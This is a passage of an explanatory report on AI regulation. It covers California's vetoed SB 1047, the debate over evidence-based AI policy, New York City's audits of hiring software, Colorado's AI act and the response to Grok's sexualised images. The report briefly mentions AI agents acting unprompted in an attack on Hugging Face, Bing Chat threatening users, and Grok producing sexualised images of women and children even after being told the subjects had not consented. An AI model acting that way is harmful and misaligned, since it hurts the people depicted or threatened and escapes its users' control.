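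The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, and not at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like the kind of event the bill's drafters had in mind, though lawyers could dispute whether it raised that risk.

### The opposition in Congress and the veto

The bill passed both chambers easily. Four professors supported it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it had no licensing system.

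Eight California Democrats in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 on 15 August. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were still in their infancy. They also thought the bill focused on extreme misuse and hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable problems such as disinformation and non-consensual deepfakes. Lofgren had addressed the evidence more directly in a 7 August letter to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties or help create weapons, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also objected that the bill tied liability to tests and guidance that did not exist yet.

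Industry groups objected more strongly. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms theoretical and the damage to California's innovation economy "all too real". It cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. This finding doesn't address the bill's main concern, since a person can misuse a model to plan a cyberattack even if the model can't learn new skills independently.

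The first of Newsom's two main reasons for his veto concerned which models the bill covered. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

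The objection about small models is sound, and the fixed cost test made the problem worse. The objection about context is weaker for the harms that the bill addressed. A rule for hiring software can regulate its use, since the employer is known and stays in one place. Someone who wants help with a weapon will not tell a regulator, which leaves regulators to act on the model, its developer and the materials for the weapon.

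Newsom's second reason was that a California law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he faulted the bill for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He was not asking for proof of harm, since a trajectory is a projection from data and he wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe. But he didn't describe what the analysis would have to show for him to sign a bill. He pointed instead to federal and state work on risk that was still under way, and to more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days. On the day of the veto he also announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The California report on frontier AI policy, which he had requested, followed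 in 2025.

### The case for a high standard of evidence

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that "highly committal policy" should rest on risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. They didn't define "highly committal", but the phrase suggests rules that are costly or hard to reverse. They reasoned that major legislation on poorly understood risks may do more harm than good. They also observed that no solid evidence supported the specific compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order.

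They wanted researchers to study the marginal risk of AI models compared with existing technologies such as search engines. If a model correctly answers a dangerous question but an ordinary web search gives the same answer, restricting the model protects nobody, and the regulator has acted on a false alarm. SB 1047 already contained a version of this test. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public sources other than a covered model.

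The statement's signatories took future danger more seriously than its title might suggest. They expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future and wanted an early warning system of laboratory tests and reports of real-world misuse. They favoured more transparency and thought a registry of capable models might help. They also proposed that researchers and policymakers agree in advance on how to respond to particular capabilities or harms, so that people who disagree about the likelihood of a disaster could still plan for one.

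Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan, who signed the statement, and Sayash Kapoor take the argument about evidence further in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. In a passage quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), they call it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, because no past data exist to calibrate predictions. They conclude that policymakers should stay noncommittal and not act on speculative estimates, and they argue against the precautionary principle.

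They are right that nobody can check such estimates against a record of similar events. This counts heavily against expensive restrictions, but much less against cheap ways of finding out more. In the earlier worked example, with a harm of 1,000 and a restriction that costs 10, restricting beats doing nothing if the probability of harm is above 1%. A perfect test that costs 1 and always reports in time beats doing nothing if the probability is above about 0.1%. A regulator who cannot tell whether the probability is 0.5% or 5% therefore doesn't know whether to restrict the product, but should buy the test either way. Doing nothing also relies on an estimate, namely that the probability is low enough to ignore.

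### The reply that the evidence is biased

Calls for evidence-based AI policy became more common around the time of the veto, and the newsletter Transformer noted that many of their proponents doubted that AI could ever cause a catastrophe. Casper and colleagues, who give the fullest reply to these calls, accept that policy needs evidence. But they argue that the existing evidence is a skewed sample, so policymakers who wait for more will systematically neglect certain risks.

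Companies decide what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's search assistant, Bing Chat, sometimes became aggressive and even threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so outside researchers could learn little from the episode.

Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily spot openly hostile statements about a group and train a model not to make them, but models trained this way still show subtler biases in the associations they make. Casper and colleagues also cite a review in which many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly measured general ability.

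A good safety record provides evidence about frequent failures but little about rare ones, and harms without precedent leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986, and those flights had encouraged engineers to discount warnings.

The research community also has biases. Its members are unrepresentative of the people AI affects, and many depend on industry money. Casper and colleagues reproduce an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers in which values related to performance far outnumbered those related to user rights or ethics. These facts give reason to expect that researchers neglect harms to some degree, but they do not show how much, or that researchers have missed a catastrophic risk.

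Appeals to evidence are weak partly because people apply them so differently. Lofgren treated AI discrimination as a demonstrated harm that deserved priority over catastrophe. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford whom Casper and colleagues quote, said there had not been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination and called regulation of it a solution in search of a problem. Neither said how much evidence would be enough, which makes the demand for evidence hard to satisfy or refute.

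### Process rules and the fifteen objectives

Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on the difference between process and substantive regulation. They argue that ignorance can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. On this view, compute thresholds are acceptable triggers for registration or reporting, but regulators should be much more careful about using them to trigger a ban.

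SB 1047 combined process rules (the protocol, audits and incident reports) with a substantive ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The argument from missing evidence therefore applied to only part of the bill. Two opponents, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), came close to saying this in a letter of 19 August to the speaker of the State Assembly. They found no sound evidentiary basis for the bill's core functions but supported its whistleblower protections and public reporting requirements. The veto blocked those provisions too.

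The fifteen objectives that Casper and colleagues propose are nearly all about producing information or making it available:

- Governments would set up AI institutes to study risks and evaluate systems (1), and developers would register their frontier models (2).
- Developers would document each model's basic features and intended behaviour (3), their own risk assessments (4), assessments by independent third parties (5) and their plans to reduce risks (6).
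- They would also report on uses and effects after release (7), security (8), computing resources (9) and shutdown procedures (10).
- The public would get redacted copies of these documents and regulators full ones (11), and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers (12).
- The remaining objectives are labels on AI-generated content (13), protection for whistleblowers (14) and prompt reports of serious incidents (15).

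SB 1047 contained some version of at least eight of these (numbers 4, 6, 8, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 15). Casper and colleagues also rated seven jurisdictions against the list as of February 2025. The table shows counts of their ratings.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
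| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The only objective that the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom each met was establishing a government AI institute. No jurisdiction fully required independent risk assessments, and none had adopted the comparison of documents in court that SB 1047 would have introduced. The ratings describe laws on paper, and the EU scored highest six months before its duties on model providers began to apply. The American row leaves out state laws. Several states, including California with SB 53, have since adopted reporting duties.

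### Whether process rules are cheap

The case for acting now depends on process rules costing little. Casper and colleagues say, without giving cost figures, that the burdens are generally far lighter than those of substantive rules, and that leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out the most demanding measures on the list. But a voluntary promise is less burdensome than a legal duty, because a company can interpret it loosely or drop it.

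Registration and incident reports are probably cheap for a company that spends $100 million on training. Independent risk assessments cost more and may delay a release. Lofgren's complaint about immature tests also applies here, since an auditor without agreed standards may charge a lot for a report that proves little. In the worked example with a harm of 1,000, raising the price of the test from 1 to 9 raises the break-even probability from about 0.1% to 0.9%, almost the same as for a full restriction.

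A further difficulty is that Casper and colleagues want the documents to have consequences. Lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a plaintiff may find the record and use it in court. Mandatory documentation would prevent this, and a developer that had recorded a serious danger would be under pressure to fix it before release. This is a good argument that process rules are effective, but it undermines the claim that they are only paperwork. The more weight courts and regulators give to the documents, the more a duty to document risks would, in effect, require developers to reduce them.

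Casper and colleagues anticipate the worry that reporting will lead to stricter laws. They answer that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers. This is a convincing defence of public reporting, but it is less reassuring to a company that faces liability under existing law as soon as the documents exist.

### What the tobacco comparison shows

According to Casper and colleagues, industries have repeatedly tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence, in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations, each saying that current evidence does not justify a proposed measure. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against climate action by the physicist Fred Singer, and the third from the letter by Lofgren and her colleagues.

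The similarity shows that the argument is easy to misuse, but people who are honestly uncertain talk the same way. In her earlier letter to Wiener, Lofgren used an almost identical sentence about restrictions on openly released models, then cited a federal report that had examined the question and recommended monitoring such models instead of restricting them. She and Eshoo also supported public reporting, which someone trying to suppress evidence would have opposed.

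The tobacco and oil companies acted in bad faith by playing down harms that researchers, sometimes their own, had already documented or predicted. Nobody has produced comparable internal evidence that AI companies knew in 2024 of a catastrophic danger and denied it. Casper and colleagues do identify a conflict of interest among the signatories of the 2024 statement. Five of the seventeen had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, including one who was a vice-president at Meta, and the statement did not disclose these ties. The statement later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name the companies. The undisclosed ties are a reason to read the statement's argument more carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

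The better lesson from tobacco is that delay can be harmful whatever its motive. Even so, Casper and colleagues draw their examples from dangers that proved real. Estimating how often it is a mistake to demand more evidence would also require counting false alarms, where the same demand would have prevented a useless rule.

### Measuring marginal risk before release

To measure marginal risk, testers have to compare the probability of harm with the model and without it. For a catastrophe, they can't observe either probability before release. They can instead give one group of people the model and another only a search engine, and compare how well each does at a harmless task that resembles part of an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the people with the model succeed and 20% of those without it. About 80 people in each group would be enough to detect that difference reliably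 by the usual statistical standards. For a very difficult task, detecting an increase in the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would take roughly 23,500 people in each group. This is why testers study easier partial tasks and then have to judge what the results mean for the whole attack.

The choice of baseline also affects how large a risk appears. If regulators compare each new model with the one before it, five successive 10% increases in a risk each look small, although together they raise it by 61%. Comparing every model with search engines, as Bommasani and colleagues suggest, avoids this problem. SB 1047 partly avoided it, since information available only from other covered models did not count as public. But once a smaller model outside the bill offered the same information, the bill's exclusion for public information would have applied.

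Marginal risk can therefore be partly measured before release, more easily for a single skill than for a disaster. Such measurements are enough to rank dangers and dismiss some claims, but not to support the position of Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whom Casper and colleagues quote as saying that regulators should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks. Some of the information he wants is available only from developers, and some only after release.

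### How far the two sides have converged

Bommasani and nineteen co-authors, again including Narayanan, returned to the subject in *Science* in July 2025. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* describes the article as explaining how policymakers can expand the evidence base now. That was the main demand of Casper and his co-authors, whose paper the article cites. The article also acknowledges that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies exploited uncertainty, and it lists its authors' ties to companies individually.

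Many of the article's recommendations match the fifteen objectives. It says governments should encourage testing before release, by both outside evaluators and the developer's own staff, and require major companies to disclose more about their safety practices. It also recommends better monitoring after release, including reports of harm, and legal protection for independent researchers who probe models in good faith. The article supports if-then protocols, in which policymakers decide in advance what they will do if particular evidence appears. This develops the 2024 proposal for agreed responses, and some developers already use a similar method for their own models.

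The two groups still differ on how much to require. The *Science* article would "incentivize" evaluation before release, while Casper and his co-authors would let governments require it. The article warns against relying entirely on compute or cost to decide who has duties, but Casper's group accepts both as triggers for process rules until governments can evaluate models well themselves. The article also treats marginal risk as central and aims to build scientific consensus. Casper's group regards forecasts of marginal risk as partly speculative and worries about industry's influence on the research that would produce a consensus.

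Under an if-then protocol, both groups could agree on a strict response to a model that shows a dangerous ability on a particular test, but still disagree about what to do with a new model that nobody has tested adequately. For such a model, Casper and his co-authors would require the developer to produce the evidence. The *Science* article relies more on incentives, and a developer that declined them could release the model untested.

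## New York City's audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain hiring software to commission a yearly audit for racial and sex bias. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial software. Unlike the drafters of SB 1047, the city's lawmakers did not have to rely on forecasts. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) cites a body of research showing that automated hiring tools can enable or worsen discrimination by race, sex and disability. Employment lawyers also already had a standard way to measure unequal results. The evidence of harm and the existing measure make hiring a favourable place to try auditing deployed systems.

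### What employers have to do

The City Council passed the law in late 2021, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), which enforces it, adopted the final rules in April 2023. They apply to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or classify candidates, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The job must be at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. Employment agencies in the city must also comply. The law covers every stage at which software screens applicants or candidates for promotion.

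The department's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), sets out their duties:

- An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year.
- The employer must publish a summary of the results, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and how each group fared.
- Candidates who live in the city must get at least 10 business days' notice of the tool and of the qualities it assesses. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, but the employer doesn't otherwise have to offer a human review.

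The law bars people from auditing a tool if they work for the employer or the software vendor, have a financial interest in either, or helped build or use the tool. The city doesn't license auditors, so each employer chooses and pays its own. Vendors may arrange audits of their products, but the employer is legally responsible for having the audit done. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year can cost up to $547,500.

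### The impact ratio

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women. Their selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75.

Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in US employment practice, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though the ratio alone can't establish whether illegal discrimination occurred. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer in the example must publish its ratio of 0.75 but may keep using the tool, as long as it complies with other discrimination laws.

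Auditors must also calculate the ratio for combinations of race and sex, and an invented example shows why.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 45 | 0.90 |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 0.70 |

The impact ratio is 0.89 for all women compared with all men, and also for all Black applicants compared with all white applicants. Black women do badly, but this shows only when the categories combine race and sex.

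### What the ratio cannot show

The ratio doesn't measure validity, which is whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose at random would score close to 1.0 and be useless. A ratio of 0.75 might result from a genuine job requirement. Federal law addresses validity separately by requiring an employer whose screening tool has a disparate impact to show that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity, as National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* explains.

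The audit required by Local Law 144 does not cover disability or age. A tool could reject every applicant with a speech impairment and still get good figures for race and sex. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, settled its first case over biased hiring software. The software automatically rejected older applicants, which the audit would not have measured.

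When groups are small, gaps between them can easily arise by chance. If the tool in the first example treated men and women exactly alike, a gap of that size would still appear in about one sample in six. With ten times as many applicants, a gap that large would almost never appear. The city therefore lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some false alarms but leaves the smallest groups without published figures.

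The ratio also counts only people who applied. If an advertisement reaches mostly men, and only 10 women apply and the tool selects three of them, the women's selection rate is still 30% and the ratio is still 0.75. The law does not cover software that decides whom to invite to apply.

Even for race and sex, the published ratio may not describe what happened to the applicants. Gerchick and colleagues identify several reasons:

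- Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to infer it. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, for a ratio of 0.9, while another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If those were all women and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.72.
- Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. If one employer's ratio is 0.6 but much larger employers have ratios near 1.0, the pooled figure will look fine.
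- For tools that give scores, the audit compares how many people in each group scored above the median. An employer may interview only the top tenth. Men and women can be equally likely to beat the median even when nearly everyone in the top tenth is a man.

### Who decides whether the law applies

Employers decide for themselves whether their software "substantially" assists a decision. Under the city's rules, it does if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each therefore has to commission an audit. It would not have to if it weighed all three equally and never used the score to overrule the others.

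The definition thus depends on an employer's internal procedures, which outsiders can't see. The law also provides no formal way to challenge the employer's decision. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews about the law with 16 auditors and other experts, and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

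Employers also have a reason to want an exemption, because a published ratio below 0.8 may help a rejected applicant or a government agency sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. Federal agencies have since pulled back from disparate-impact cases under an executive order of April 2025. But New York State wrote disparate-impact liability into its own law in December 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, so publishing a low ratio still carries legal risk.

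### What researchers found on employers' websites

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers and the employers' pages on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the findings and asked employers to correct any errors.

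The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice. The employers sampled were mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not have seen notices that employers send to applicants.

These figures don't show how many employers complied, because an employer without a published audit might use no such software, might have decided its software is exempt, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City. That reduces the risk of biased software, but it reduces discrimination only if the people who replaced the software are fairer,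 and the law doesn't require figures on their decisions.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This pattern is consistent with employers withholding bad results, though Wright and colleagues cannot prove that they did. Before the study began, one employer had removed, without explanation, an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

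Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may not be covered by the law.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits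 Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. The department's low count is hard to trust because it had not used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

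The department had found the 32 companies in lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. All of them had published audits, so even a perfect review of them would have missed employers that should have published an audit but did not.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. This is a weak defence, because a regulator that relies on complaints will find little evidence of non-compliance whether or not employers comply. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Those it accepted included handling complaints better and checking that employers renew their audits each year. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all the potential violations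 that the Comptroller's staff had found.

The department now has more capacity. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and plans for 71 more staff. The department's largest settlement of 2026, $131.5 million from DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay. The city has also passed a law requiring a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees, information that Local Law 144 has not been able to provide.

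### Faults that better drafting could fix

The lawmakers and the department chose the narrow scope. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would lead to some unnecessary audits of tools that hardly affect decisions. Such false alarms seem acceptable because an audit restricts nobody, though small employers may find the fees a burden.

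Enforcement by complaint suits harms that victims can see. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know software was involved, and an employer that breaks the law by giving no notice keeps the applicant from finding out. Wright and colleagues propose a central register of audits in a standard format, which would let officials find missing or outdated ones without waiting for complaints. The city could go further and require employers that use such software but consider it exempt to file a short declaration, so that officials could check the claim.

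Wright and colleagues wrote that the city's present law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller's staff concluded that the department may do so but rarely does. An amendment could settle the question.

The law's lack of a pass mark is harder to fix. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. A strict limit of 0.8 would fail tools that the current law allows, but it would also fail some based on small samples. Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has instead prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports. This gives applicants a rule about results, but someone still has to obtain evidence that a tool discriminates.

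Employers might publish more if the law gave them a safe harbour, meaning some protection from lawsuits over the results they disclose. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered one. Full protection would be bad for applicants, who would learn of discrimination but lose the means to challenge it. Protecting employers for a limited period, while they fix or replace the tool, would keep most of the incentive to publish and harm applicants less.

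### Limits of auditing systems in use

Even a better law would leave other weaknesses, starting with auditors' limited access to the software. Most employers lease their software, so the vendor holds the model and its training data, and usually neither the employer nor its auditor can examine them. An auditor who sees only the results can detect a disparity but may be unable to explain it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

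Requiring vendors to cooperate would help, but a city has little power over companies based elsewhere, so a state or national government would probably have to impose the requirement. Courts may also put pressure on vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had applied for more than 150 jobs through Workday's software alleges that the software discriminated against older applicants. In July 2024 a federal court let claims against Workday proceed on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. If vendors are liable for the results, they have a reason to test their products themselves.

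The result of any audit also depends on what the auditor measures, and companies will tend to improve whatever that is. Auditors could report several measures, including results at the employer's actual cut-off score, a test of validity and the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Reporting more measures would make audits harder to manipulate, but also harder for job seekers to understand. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by staff of the auditing firm Eticas, also treats the reliability of the data as a problem that lawmakers elsewhere should address.

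Auditors who meet the independence rules still have an interest in being hired again. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found companies and outside auditors reporting false data. A regulator could assign auditors at random, pay them from a fee charged to all employers, and repeat some audits to check the results. Paying auditors raises the same problem in audits of frontier developers, where few outsiders have the necessary expertise and the only clients are a handful of companies.

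Finally, an audit based on real use finds harm only after it has happened. In the first example, women would have received 32 places at the men's selection rate but got 24. The audit does nothing for the eight who missed out, and a biased tool may process a whole year's applicants before the next audit. Testing before use would catch some problems earlier, and the city allows artificial test data when real data are scarce. But it sets no standards for such data, and Gerchick and colleagues found problems in how auditors had used them. More frequent checks would limit the number of people affected, and compensation could make up for part of the loss. Waiting for evidence is easier to justify here than for a catastrophe, because an employer can withdraw a biased tool and the damage from each decision is limited, but applicants still bear the harm caused by the delay.

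### Colorado's broader law

New York City's law requires employers to measure and publish unequal results but not to prevent them. Colorado's 2024 AI Act tried to intervene at an earlier stage and in more areas. It covered "high-risk" systems used in important decisions about jobs, health care, education, housing and other necessities. Developers and the organisations using their systems would have had a duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the act also required annual impact assessments.

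Colorado's AI act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with "reservations", and legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). On 14 May 2026, weeks before it was due to start on 30 June, he signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but keeps the duties to disclose the use of automated tools and maintain records, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Colorado thus abandoned its act's central duties, whereas the EU had only postponed its duties on high-risk uses. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

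Colorado's replacement for its AI Act was not in force at the end of 2026 either. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general has issued draft rules. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the new law. The law applies when a tool "materially" influences a decision, so its reach will depend partly on whether companies can decide for themselves what that word means, as New York's employers do with "substantially".

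## Sexualised images made with Grok

The sexualised images that people made with Grok in December 2025 and January 2026 were public from the start, whereas applicants rejected by biased hiring software rarely know what happened to them. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and is available inside X, the social network he also owns. For several weeks, X users had Grok undress women and children in photographs, often in public replies. If evidence of harm ever leads to quick action, it should have in this case, because the harm was so visible.

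### What happened on X

Just before Christmas 2025, X added an "edit image" button that let users alter any picture on the platform with a short text instruction. Complaints soon followed, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, which draws on a report by the news agency AFP. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes pictures of children undressed, in sexual positions and sometimes suffering physical harm. Users also targeted politicians. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions fake images of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini.

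Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at "at least 23,000", citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. CCDH's figure is an estimate from a sample. The group took 20,000 images at random from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X in 11 days from 29 December, and found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children:

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000.

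The figure of 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH also estimated about 3 million sexualised images in total, but that count included images of people in swimwear and underwear, a much wider category than illegal material. The New York Times, using a more conservative method, estimated at least 1.8 million over nine days.

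On 9 January, X limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers, so people could still pay to make abusive images. On 14 January, it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. But BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) cites Politico's reporting that X's changes did not apply to Grok's built-in assistant. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said that the people shown had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

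### How governments responded

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines within the week. All three restored access by early February, after the company promised better safeguards. A block takes effect quickly because officials don't have to prove a violation first, but it cuts off everyone who uses the service for harmless purposes.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. It has examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X's moderators handled those reports. In October 2026 Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to think so, it must send X a provisional view and consider the reply before making a final decision. Through the investigation, Ofcom also discovered that people using accounts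 without age checks could sometimes see pornography on X, and X fixed the problem.

Ofcom could not investigate images that people created in the standalone Grok service, because the act does not fully cover chatbots. xAI nevertheless restricted that service in January after Ofcom approached it, and has since blocked pornographic images for users in the UK. The company made these changes before any ruling, but Ofcom had not established that it could require them.

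The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. On 3 December, Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* lists only two DSA fines so far, including one of €120 million against X in December 2025 over matters unrelated to Grok's images. Vergnolle also notes that the US government is heavily pressuring European regulators to enforce the DSA less strictly.

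In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later demanded that xAI stop producing the images. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, already made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, but its requirement that platforms remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request did not take effect until May 2026. xAI also faces lawsuits. Vergnolle cites allegations that the company trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and left out industry-standard safeguards.

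### From first evidence to binding rule

The table counts days from 24 December 2025, an approximate date for the first evidence.

| Event | Date | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| X limits image generation in replies to subscribers | 9 January 2026 | 16 |
| Indonesia blocks Grok | 10 January | 17 |
| Ofcom opens its investigation | 12 January | 19 |
| X announces restrictions for all users | 14 January | 21 |
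| European Commission opens its investigation | 26 January | 33 |
| EU negotiators have provisionally agreed on a ban | 8 May | 135 |
| EU adopts the ban | 8 July | 196 |
| The ban applies | 2 December | 343 |

The May date is that of Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), which reported the provisional deal.

The first three weeks support the claim that documented harm draws fast action. But at the rate CCDH estimated, Grok made about 270,000 sexualised images each day, of which some 2,100 appeared to show children. X could stop Grok from making more, but nobody could recall copies of the existing images.

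Regulators also relied on precaution. The Commission and Ofcom could open investigations within weeks because lawmakers had adopted the DSA in 2022 and the Online Safety Act in 2023, both of which require platforms to assess risks in advance. Ofcom had to rely on persuasion where it had no such law to enforce, as with the standalone service.

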